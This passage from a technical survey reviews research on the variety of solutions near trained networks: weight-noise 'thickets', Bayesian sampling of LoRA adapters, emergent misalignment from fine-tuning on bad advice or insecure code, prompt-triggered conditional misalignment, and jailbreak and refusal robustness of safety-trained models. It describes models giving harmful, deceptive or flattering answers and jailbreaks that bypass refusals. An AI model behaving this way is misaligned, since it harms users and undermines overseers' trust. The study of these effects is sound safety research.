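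One can also mix a few such strings into ordinary data. If they make up a fraction a of the new distribution, the KL divergence is −log(1 − a), or about a. The theorem's condition then allows about one such string in 20,000. At that rate, a network that gets every one of them wrong loses only 0.005 percentage points of accuracy, so it stays near-optimal. The theorem concerns average loss and doesn't guarantee that near-optimal models agree on any particular input.

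A companion theorem covers small changes to the training set. If two datasets of n examples differ in K of them, any model whose error rate is within a given tolerance of the optimum on one is within that tolerance plus 2K/n on the other. For example, if 50 of 50,000 training strings are changed to ones that contradict the counting rule, a network that counts has at most 0.1 percentage points more training error, so it is still near-optimal under a slightly wider tolerance. Something similar may have happened with MNLI, if too few of its examples contradict the shortcuts to affect accuracy much.

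The same 50 strings matter much more when sampling from the posterior. If the counting network gives each correct label a probability of 0.01, each string adds 4.6 nats to its total loss, and all 50 add 230. At T = 1, this lowers the network's posterior density by a factor of e^230, or about 10^100. A few counterexamples can therefore rule out a solution when sampling from the posterior, even if its average error is small enough to accept.

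## Solutions near a pretrained language model

Adding random noise to a pretrained model's weights is a simpler way to find nearby solutions than fine-tuning it repeatedly. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested this on models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Many noisy copies of the larger models scored better than the original on a given task.

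### How often noise improves a score

Gan and Isola call the share of successful guesses the *solution density*. If s(θ) is a model's score on a task, the density is

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m,

where ε adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and m is the required improvement. A "solution" in this sense is a model with a better task score, whatever its training loss.

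With σ = 0.005, the density rose with model size at every margin tested. Among 500 noisy copies of each model, the share that matched or beat the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

Very small noise should produce a share near one half unless the model is already at an optimum. It changes a smooth score by about g·ε, where g is the score's gradient, and this change is as likely to be positive as negative. Larger noise also damages the model generally, so a model that tolerates noise poorly will have a low density at a fixed σ even if better weights lie closer to the original. This seems true of the smallest Qwen model. In a later experiment with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, voting among selected noisy copies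 raised its GSM8K accuracy from 39.9% to 54.1%, while voting over repeated answers from the original reached 41.0%. The trend with model size therefore reflects tolerance of noise as well as the number of good neighbours.

### Specialists and generalists

A noisy copy that improves on one task might improve on all of them, or it might be a specialist. To find out, Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks: four in mathematics and one each in programming, story ordering and chemistry. They then computed the correlation C_jk between the rankings for each pair of tasks j and k. The *spectral discordance* is

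D = 1 − (average of C_jk over all pairs of different tasks).

D is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. With seven tasks, D can be at most 7/6 (about 1.17), which happens when the rankings oppose each other as much as possible. D rose steadily with model size, and the copies formed groups with similar strengths and weaknesses, such as being strong in mathematics but weak in chemistry. Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists.

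One proposed explanation is that pretraining minimizes an average loss over many tasks, so the weights can be a good compromise without being the best for any one task. Suppose a model has a single weight w and two tasks, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The average loss is lowest at w = 0, where both losses are 1. Moving w to 0.1 lowers the first loss to 0.81 and raises the second to 1.21. With M tasks, the gradients sum to zero at the minimum of the average loss. If they also have equal lengths, the loss changes caused by small noise have an average correlation of −1/(M − 1) between tasks, which corresponds to the maximum value of D. Pretraining averages over more than the seven benchmarks, so the benchmarks need not conflict this strongly.

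A D near 1 is weaker evidence than this account suggests, because it requires only that the rankings be unrelated. Chance differences between copies on a finite set of questions would also produce it. Noise that damages a small model's general ability would lower all its scores together and pull D towards 0, so part of the rise in D with model size may again come from larger models tolerating noise better. A D clearly above 1 would show that gains on one task tend to come at the expense of others.

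### Three regimes in a small network

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a one-dimensional signal. They gave 1,000 noisy copies of the network the start of a straight line to continue, with σ = 0.002 in the main demonstration.

Without pretraining, the noise hardly changed the predictions. Much larger noise did change them, but no copy continued the line well. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other signals, the copies continued the same opening in many different ways, and some followed the line closely. They call this the thicket regime. After pretraining on lines alone, the original was almost perfect and its copies barely differed from it. They call this regime a plateau.

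The variety near this network's trained weights came from variety in its training data. The network had learned to continue several kinds of signal, and adding noise to the weights changed which kind it produced from an ambiguous opening. In the experiments with groups and brackets, by contrast, separate training runs learned different rules from the same data. Gan and Isola leave open whether variety in the training data also produces the thickets around language models.

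### Guessing and voting

Random search can find good noisy copies of a pretrained model if they are common. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 noisy copies, scores each on 200 training examples, and keeps the best 50. Those 50 copies then answer each new question separately, and the method returns their most common answer. The procedure resembles guess-and-check on small networks, except that the guesses are close to the pretrained model's weights. When Gan and Isola tried it around untrained weights, accuracy stayed near zero.

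One reason so few guesses are enough may be that only a small number of directions in weight space matter. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) points to evidence that useful updates lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than the model has weights. Noise in the remaining directions would then do little harm.

On Countdown, RandOpt raised accuracy from 10.8% to 63.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 64.8% to 85.0% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. RandOpt often matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same training compute, but it used 50 votes per question, while the reinforcement-learning models answered each question once. With 50 votes, the OLMo models trained by reinforcement learning reached about 79% on Countdown. The best single noisy copy did much worse than the group of 50.

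Part of the gain came from better formatting. GSM8K's strict marking accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker, so a model can solve a problem and still get no credit. Gan and Isola compared the answers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with those of its 50 selected copies. On 19.0% of the questions, the original had the right number in the wrong format and the copies fixed the format. On another 12.3%, the original had the wrong number and the copies got it right. The copies missed 0.7% that the original had answered correctly. About three fifths of the newly accepted answers therefore came from fixing the format, and some of the rest may be due to voting.

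### Similar gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then removed the weight noise in stages. On Countdown, adding noise to every weight of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and voting raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to one component of the model's first layer recovered at least 85% of that gain, whichever component they chose.

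Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged and added noise to the logits, the scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. For each guess, they drew one random number per token and added it to that token's logit at every step and for every question. They selected the best 50 sets of numbers and took votes as before. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised OLMo's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3% with 1,000 guesses. Adding noise to all the weights gave 74.7% with 1,000 guesses and 80.7% with 5,000. Ordinary random sampling from the unchanged model, with a majority vote but no selection, gave 77.7%.

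Most of the gain for strong models can come from producing varied answers and voting on them. Selection mattered more for weaker models, though not always because it found better reasoning. On a chemistry task, the selected copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave the most common label for 76% of the questions. They scored 24.9%, far above plain voting but below the 31.9% a model would get by always giving that label.

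Dufour and colleagues also explain that noise in the weights and noise in the logits have similar effects because small weight noise changes the logits almost linearly. At σ = 0.001, a linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in OLMo's preferred next token. The figure fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, where the approximation fails, so the explanation applies better to RandOpt's gains than to the density measurements. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist near the pretrained weights. Their language experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights.

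They also tried shifted data, using DINOv3, an image model with 6.7 billion weights. They added noise to its weights, fitted a new classifier to each noisy copy, and measured accuracy on the group of test images where the model did worst. Accuracy rose by 1.0 percentage point on satellite images and 0.3 on photographs of birds. Randomly changing only the class scores raised it by 6.2 and 5.0 points. A fixed correction for how often the model chose each class raised it by 3.7 and 5.0 points, so most of that improvement came from adjusting a bias towards certain classes. They found no specialists for the shifted images by adding random noise, though some may exist near the original weights.

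### A Gaussian ball is not a posterior

The noisy copies are random perturbations of one network, like those Fort and colleagues made from image classifiers. Solution density is the share of solutions in a Gaussian ball centred on that network, and it depends on the chosen σ. Because the network has so many weights, nearly all the samples lie in a thin shell around it, so the measurement describes that shell and not the region inside. The shell's radius is about σ times the square root of the number of weights, or about 270 for 3 billion weights and σ = 0.005.

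Gan and Isola also selected copies by task score and set no limit on their pretraining loss. Sampling from a posterior would limit that loss much more tightly. By the earlier formula, a typical sample at T = 1 has a loss at most d/(2n) above the minimum, which is 0.0015 nats per token for 3 billion weights and a trillion training tokens. If noise raised a copy's pretraining loss by 0.01 nats per token, a sampler would almost never draw that copy, however well it did on Countdown.

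The experiments show that many models with different strengths lie close to a large pretrained model in weight space. They do not show how common such models are among weight settings with equal training loss, or how separately pretrained models would differ. The same limits apply to experiments that add noise to the weights of safety-trained models.

### Langevin sampling of a low-rank adapter

Langevin sampling could draw from a defined posterior, but running it on a whole language model takes a lot of compute and storage. Each saved sample of a model with 4 billion weights takes 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Noise in every weight can also easily destroy a model's predictions, as the local chains on Pythia-1B showed. Researchers therefore usually sample only a small addition to the model.

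*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ with p rows and q columns, and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + BA, where B is p × r and A is r × q.

The rank r is small, often 8. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, A and B together have 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer than the 16.8 million in the full matrix. In most models, only some of the matrices are adapted, so the overall reduction is larger. *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The trained pair A and B is called an adapter.

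Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, describe the resulting posterior, which covers only the adapter. With n fine-tuning examples, it is

posterior(A, B) ∝ p(A, B) · exp(−nL(W₀ + BA)).

Sampling low-rank adapters can only find solutions that differ from one pretrained model by a low-rank change. The distance between two adapters' parameters is also a poor measure of how much the solutions differ. An adapter adds the product of two matrices, BA, to a pretrained weight matrix, so doubling B and halving A changes the parameters but not the function.

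Fine-tuning sets are small, which makes barriers easier to cross, but crossing them can still take extremely long. With about 5,000 examples and a barrier of 0.01 nats per example, the waiting-time factor at T = 1 is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, compared with about 10^217 for 50,000 examples.

*Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2025) argues that SGLD has no mechanism to keep sampled models different from each other, so they may all end up in the same mode. Its method adds a training term that rewards differences between models. This can increase variety, but the proportion of models showing each behaviour then depends on the strength of the reward and no longer matches that behaviour's probability under the original posterior.

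Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, train adapters to specialize in different parts of the data. Each training example mainly updates the adapters that already fit it well. A specialist may fit only part of the data, whereas a posterior sample has to fit all of it. The adapters can therefore predict well as a group even if no single adapter is a solution.

### A robust sampler for adapters

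Sahin, Kaya and colleagues ran the most direct test of Langevin methods on adapters in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (October 2026). They first compared small-batch gradients with full-data gradients while fine-tuning Qwen3-4B. Some small-batch gradients had extremely large errors, and the average error was larger further from the final weights. Standard theory for SGLD does not account for either pattern.

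Their sampler limits these errors at each step:

1. Compute the gradient for each of four training examples.
2. Find the geometric median of the first three, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.
3. Add the difference between the fourth gradient and this median, shortening the difference if it exceeds a limit.
4. Give the result to the optimizer AdamW, then add Gaussian noise to the adapter.

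The experiments used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical images. SLAKE required a version of Qwen3-4B that accepts images. The adapters had rank 8, and each method ran with four seeds. The table shows losses on the test questions.

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA loss | SLAKE accuracy | SLAKE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
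| One adapter | 91.4% | 0.617 | 89.2% | 1.070 |
| One adapter with weight decay | 91.5% | 0.583 | 89.4% | 0.954 |
| One adapter, confidence rescaled | 91.4% | 0.293 | 89.2% | 0.278 |
| Dropout during testing | 91.3% | 0.545 | 89.4% | 0.832 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 adapters | 91.6% | 0.459 | 90.0% | 0.660 |
| Laplace | 91.9% | 0.317 | 89.4% | 0.283 |
| BLoB | 90.8% | 0.299 | 88.9% | 0.242 |
| ScalaBL | 90.9% | 0.285 | 89.2% | 0.254 |
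| TFB | 91.1% | 0.441 | 89.2% | 0.701 |
| Plain Langevin | 86.7% | 0.370 | 89.9% | 0.289 |
| Robust Langevin | 92.1% | 0.264 | 90.6% | 0.254 |

Laplace and TFB fit a Gaussian around a finished adapter, while BLoB and ScalaBL learn one during training. The robust sampler had the highest accuracy on both datasets, but it beat the deep ensemble by only about two questions on each test, out of 500 and 355 questions. Rescaling the confidence of a single adapter achieved most of the same reduction in loss, so the sampler's lower loss is not evidence of varied solutions either.

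The "samples" are the end points of ten independent training runs, not successive states of a chain that has settled. The added noise was also tiny. On OpenBookQA, the noise alone would move each weight by a standard deviation of about 0.000002 over 5,000 steps. In plain SGLD, this much noise would correspond to a temperature of about 4.5 × 10^−8. Sahin and colleagues used no explicit prior, after finding that a Gaussian one made no meaningful difference to performance. Without a prior, the target is not a proper probability distribution, because B can grow without limit while A shrinks. The experiment is therefore much closer to repeated training with a robust gradient than to posterior sampling. No other method in the table used that gradient without the noise, so the comparison cannot show whether the noise helped.

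The theoretical guarantee does not fill this gap. It applies to a version of the sampler with a different step-size rule. It also bounds only the relative Fisher information, which is the average squared difference between the slopes of the sampled and target log-densities. Suppose the target has two equal, well-separated peaks and every sample comes from one of them. The sampled density there is twice the target density, so the slopes of their logarithms agree and the relative Fisher information is close to zero, even though the sampler has missed half the distribution.

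Sahin and colleagues did not report how often their adapters disagreed, and they tested them only on the ordinary test sets. Samplawski and colleagues found that accuracy on OpenBookQA depends mostly on what the model learned before fine-tuning, so that benchmark would be a weak test of variety among adapters.

### Adapters on shifted data

Samplawski and colleagues tested nine of the methods, all except Langevin sampling, on shifted data by adding increasing noise to SLAKE's medical images. Every method lost accuracy. At the strongest noise, single adapters were still confident when they were wrong, while the four Gaussian methods were much less confident. Rescaling a single adapter's confidence was again competitive.

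In another test, they trained adapters to evaluate logic circuits drawn as diagrams and tested them on the same kind of problem written as formulas. The skill transferred well from diagrams to formulas but not from formulas to diagrams, whichever method they used. Averaging over several adapters did not fix this.

Like the earlier notMNIST test, these tests measure only the averaged prediction. The entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions measures how much the adapters disagree. Samplawski and colleagues used this difference to choose which training examples to label next, but not to compare adapters on the shifted data.

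## Narrow and general solutions to harmful fine-tuning data

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to answer programming requests with code containing hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. They called this effect, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad output makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, *emergent misalignment*. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the effect did not appear in the original tests when the training answers were secure code, or when users in the training data asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

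The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked these eight after seeing the results. The rate was 20% on these eight questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

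*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) replicates the effect. Three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on 168 prompts from outside their training domains.

Suppose every fine-tuning example is a piece of bad medical advice. The *narrow* solution, a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions, fits these examples. So does the *general* solution, a model that gives bad answers to everything. The examples include no other subjects, so they don't determine which solution is right, just as the shared half of two group tables did not determine the rest.

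### Forcing the narrow solution

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why fine-tuning finds the general solution in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (ICLR 2026). The figures below come from their earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. They first tried to limit the bad answers to medical questions by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment reached zero at a dilution of 1 to 12, but at that level the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

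They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + β · KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

The second term is zero when the fine-tuned model makes the same predictions as the original on non-medical text. GPT-4o produced that text by turning each medical example into a parallel one about another subject, such as finance, with a good answer and a bad one. With a large β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

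With a smaller β, some models scored 0% on the general questions but became generally misaligned when Soligo and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuned weights by a constant. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show. The researchers analysed only models that stayed narrow under this scaling.

They made three pairs of narrow and general solutions, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One pair used a steering vector, a single learned vector added to the model's internal activations. The other two used low-rank adapters, one pair with rank 1 and the other with rank 32.

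Even without the penalty, training repeatedly on a small number of examples also produced narrow models. About four examples worked for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for rank 32. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Efficiency, stability and reversion

*Efficiency* here means reaching a low training loss with a small change to the model. Soligo and colleagues scaled each solution up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and each one's lowest loss was still higher than that of the general solution of the same type.

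The two are therefore not equally good fits. With a tight enough loss tolerance, only the general one counts as a solution.

In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers offered a hypothesis for why a generally misaligned model predicts bad medical advice better than a narrow one. The narrow model would need an internal test for whether a question is medical, and even rare failures of this test would add a lot to its loss. For example, suppose the general model always gives the next word of the bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.55 on 98% of examples, but only 0.001 on the 2% that it fails to recognize as medical. Its average probability is higher, at 0.54, but so is its average loss, at 0.72. A reader objected that language models recognize medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researcher had not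 measured how often such a test fails.

To measure *stability*, they added noise to each solution x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y, where y is random and perpendicular to x.

At ε = 0.1, for instance, the result keeps 99.5% of the original and adds a perpendicular part a tenth as large as y. In all three pairs, the training loss rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one.

Finally, Soligo and colleagues took narrow solutions, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the adapters reverted to the general solution. So the penalty had been keeping the model narrow, and any barrier between the two solutions was too low to stop ordinary training from crossing it. Adding the penalty to a general solution also eventually made it narrow. They found this unsurprising, since the penalty pushes directly against general misalignment,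 whereas removing it adds no new pressure.

### From stability to volume

A solution whose loss stays low under larger perturbations has more low-loss space around it, so the general solution may also occupy more volume. This link is an inference because the research update does not cover volume.

If it holds, the difference in volume could be very large. Suppose the loss is quadratic around both solutions and rises twice as fast around the narrow one in each of 1,000 directions. The region around the narrow solution where the loss stays within a given tolerance is then smaller by a factor of √2 in each of those directions, so its volume is smaller by a factor of 2^500, or about 10^150.

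Random noise does not measure volume reliably. How much it raises the loss depends on the average curvature over all directions, while volume depends on the product of the curvatures. For example, if one solution has curvatures of 1 and 1 in its two directions and another has 4 and 0.01, random noise raises the loss about twice as much at the second. But the second's low-loss region has five times the area, because it extends much further along the flat direction. Scherlis and Belrose faced the same difficulty when rare, long directions dominated their volume estimates.

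The size of the solutions also complicates the comparison. If y is as long as x, the noise is proportional to the solution's length, so a narrow solution 1.5 times as long as the general one moves 1.5 times as far at the same ε. If both basins are quadratic and equally wide, the narrow solution's loss then rises 2.25 times as much. Comparing volumes would require perturbations of equal absolute size.

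The general solution could also be more probable without occupying more volume. If its loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example, 6,000 examples raise its posterior density relative to the narrow solution by a factor of e^60, or about 10^26, at T = 1. A Gaussian prior centred on the original model would raise it further, because the general solution is closer to that model. The experiments give good evidence that training on this data favours the general solution, but they don't separate the contributions of fit, distance and volume.

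### Other ways to reach a narrow solution

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, did not find an alternative minimum by changing the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using schedules that restart or cycle the learning rate, much like the exploration stage of cyclical sampling. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss was also better aligned on other questions, since a large gap might indicate such a minimum.

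With 24 questions, the largest gaps were 10 to 19 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, they shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so most of the apparent difference was noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce general misalignment.

Stopping early worked better for some data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both random seeds, and three more did with only one seed. In the seven affected runs, the last checkpoint without a significant difference in misalignment had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average. These checkpoints behaved like narrow solutions, with no penalty on other subjects.

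"No significant difference" is a weak criterion, since a small effect can go undetected. One Llama-3.1-70B seed counted as unaffected despite a difference of 0.99 points on a ten-point scale (p = 0.051). The 93% figure measures how often the model writes insecure code, not its training loss, so the early checkpoints may fit the data less well than the final ones. If so, further training could lower the loss by moving the model towards the general solution.

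Early stopping failed on reckless medical advice, the kind of data that Soligo and colleagues used. All 12 models trained on it became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of the trained skill without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap in meaning between advice that endangers patients and the questions about harm in their test. How hard it is to learn a narrow solution evidently depends on the training data and on what counts as outside its domain.

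Adding the right examples to the harmful data can also help. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, scored ordinary question-and-answer pairs by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predicted them than an aligned model did. They mixed in the highest-scoring pairs, except refusals, because those had made the model's answers less coherent. The model still learned the narrow misalignment but did not become generally misaligned. Randomly chosen pairs worked less well, which may help explain why mixing in good advice failed for Soligo and colleagues.

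In the same experiments, a KL penalty prevented both kinds of misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the harmful training examples, so it opposed the behaviour that the data taught. Soligo and colleagues applied theirs only to other subjects, so the model could still change on medical questions.

A model can score zero on the general questions without being narrow. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt that required answers formatted as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%, although the questions still had nothing to do with code. This is a third kind of solution, which gives harmful answers on any subject, but only when the prompt resembles the training data. A penalty computed on ordinary non-medical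 prompts might not exclude it.

### Response length and rapid recovery

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model moves in and out of misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, alternating between harmful and safe financial advice and starting with either one. The harmful answers came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to each of the same 6,000 questions. At regular intervals, they asked the model each of the eight standard questions 50 times.

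The first harmful phase produced misalignment, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and a second harmful phase did not bring it back. These results looked like evidence that misalignment is shallow and that recovery lasts.

The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second harmful phase made the model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The difference in length had therefore made recovery look faster and more permanent than it was.

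This criticism doesn't apply to the initial misalignment, which appeared before the model had seen any of the longer safe answers. Response length is also unlikely to explain the efficiency result, since Soligo and colleagues measured the loss of both solutions on the same medical answers. But the experiment does make a model's recovery speed weaker evidence about the shape of the region the model occupies.

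Rao and colleagues also looked for an abrupt turn in the direction the adapter's weights move, which has been reported as an internal sign of emergent misalignment. They saw one around step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour. In later phases, the direction swung repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

### How general the general solution is

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the general solution gives harmful answers less often as questions get further from the training data. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activations on each prompt and measured their distance from the average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored how harmful the answers were.

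Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, distance and harmfulness had an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These figures overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the best layer for each model. Distance also partly reflects the type of question. Open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data for the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code.

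The form of the training data mattered as much as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, and insecure code as requests for advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment on the standard questions fell by 52.5% on average. If fine-tuning simply switched on a general tendency to do harm, changing the format should have made less difference.

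They also tested whether all emergently misaligned models share one internal direction. To find the direction for a model, researchers compare its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%.

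On a broader set of prompts, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code and −0.08 for models prompted to act evil. Li and colleagues take this difference as evidence against the view that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. However, the correlations for the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and one of these models behaved much like its fine-tuned version.

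None of these experiments constructs a narrow solution or compares its efficiency and stability with those of a general one, so they don't contradict the measurements of Soligo and colleagues. They do change the interpretation of "general", because the solution that training tends to reach affects behavior well beyond medicine, but its effects are weaker on topics further from medicine and depend on the dataset.

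Models that misbehave at the same overall rate can also do so in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions from the training domain and checked that the models had not merely lost ability. Some models with nearly equal rates on the standard questions had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. The study used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so the differences may come from the model, the dataset or chance. To learn how much general solutions to the same data differ, researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds and compare the profiles.

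## Safety-trained models that share the same safety data

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, mostly from examples of such requests paired with refusals. Like the bad advice that produces emergent misalignment, these examples do not fully determine how a model behaves on other prompts. In particular, they cannot cover all *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in a story, a role or other text that makes a refusal less likely. Two models can therefore learn the same safety data about equally well and still fail on different jailbreaks.

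Researchers have tested this by making progressively larger changes to how a model is produced. The smallest change is adding random noise to the finished weights, and the largest is doing a new pretraining run.

### Random noise in the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues, in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), added noise to four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They drew a random direction d, scaled it in each layer to the length of that layer's weights, and moved the model part of the way along it:

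θ → θ + αd

At α = 0.1, for example, the change to each layer is one tenth the length of that layer's weight vector. They gave each altered model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it did not refuse.

Close to the original weights, all four models refused about as often as before. Further out, refusal rates fell almost immediately, whereas scores on knowledge tests declined gradually from the original weights outward. Peng and colleagues named the safe region the *safety basin*. They defined it by refusals rather than training loss, so it is not a basin in the sense used so far, and some altered models inside it may fit the safety data worse than the original does. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. This method would count gibberish as a failure to refuse, but they found that the models still wrote fluently after they had stopped refusing.

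Random changes to the weights make a model's safety look more robust than it is. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2-7B-chat, one of the four models, failed to refuse 85.2% of harmful requests, up from 0.2%. *AsFT* (2025) reports that the safe region is much narrower along the direction of harmful fine-tuning than along the line between the unaligned and aligned weights. Where the noise is added may also matter. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added it to the activations instead of the weights, and harmful outputs rose by up to 27%.

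Jailbreaks were much more sensitive to weight noise than plain requests. Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA2 on six prompts that earlier attacks had found effective against it. Four of the six worked on the original model, but some copies with slightly altered weights resisted most of them. With only six prompts, each one changes the success rate by about 17 percentage points. The attackers had also kept these prompts because they worked on the original weights, so noise was more likely to break them than to improve them. Testing whether the altered copies have weaknesses of their own would require prompts chosen without reference to any one model.

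### A new seed for later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model refuse fewer unsafe requests, and the size of the drop depends partly on chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model separately on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing questions about safety. They ran each combination with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils.

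Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

Some of that difference probably comes from randomness in text generation. A language model usually picks each token at random, and the decoding temperature (unrelated to a sampler's temperature) controls how random the choice is. Fraser and colleagues describe the extreme case while discussing a decoding temperature of 0.7, at which the same model can score differently each time it is evaluated. At this score level, that randomness alone would typically spread five scores over at most about 5 percentage points. The observed spread was 9 points, but it was the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, and the largest of 20 spreads will usually be well above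 the typical one. The seed probably mattered, but this example does not show by how much.

The content of the data had a clearer effect. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with answers that Llama-3.2-1B had generated itself, fine-tuning on the same questions raised harmfulness much less.

Seeds can also matter during safety fine-tuning. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes on Qwen3-8B. The largest differences between seeds were 2.3 percentage points in the rate of unsafe answers and 8.0 points in how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

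All these figures are averages over many requests, so they do not show whether two models fail on the same ones.

### The last one per cent of pretraining

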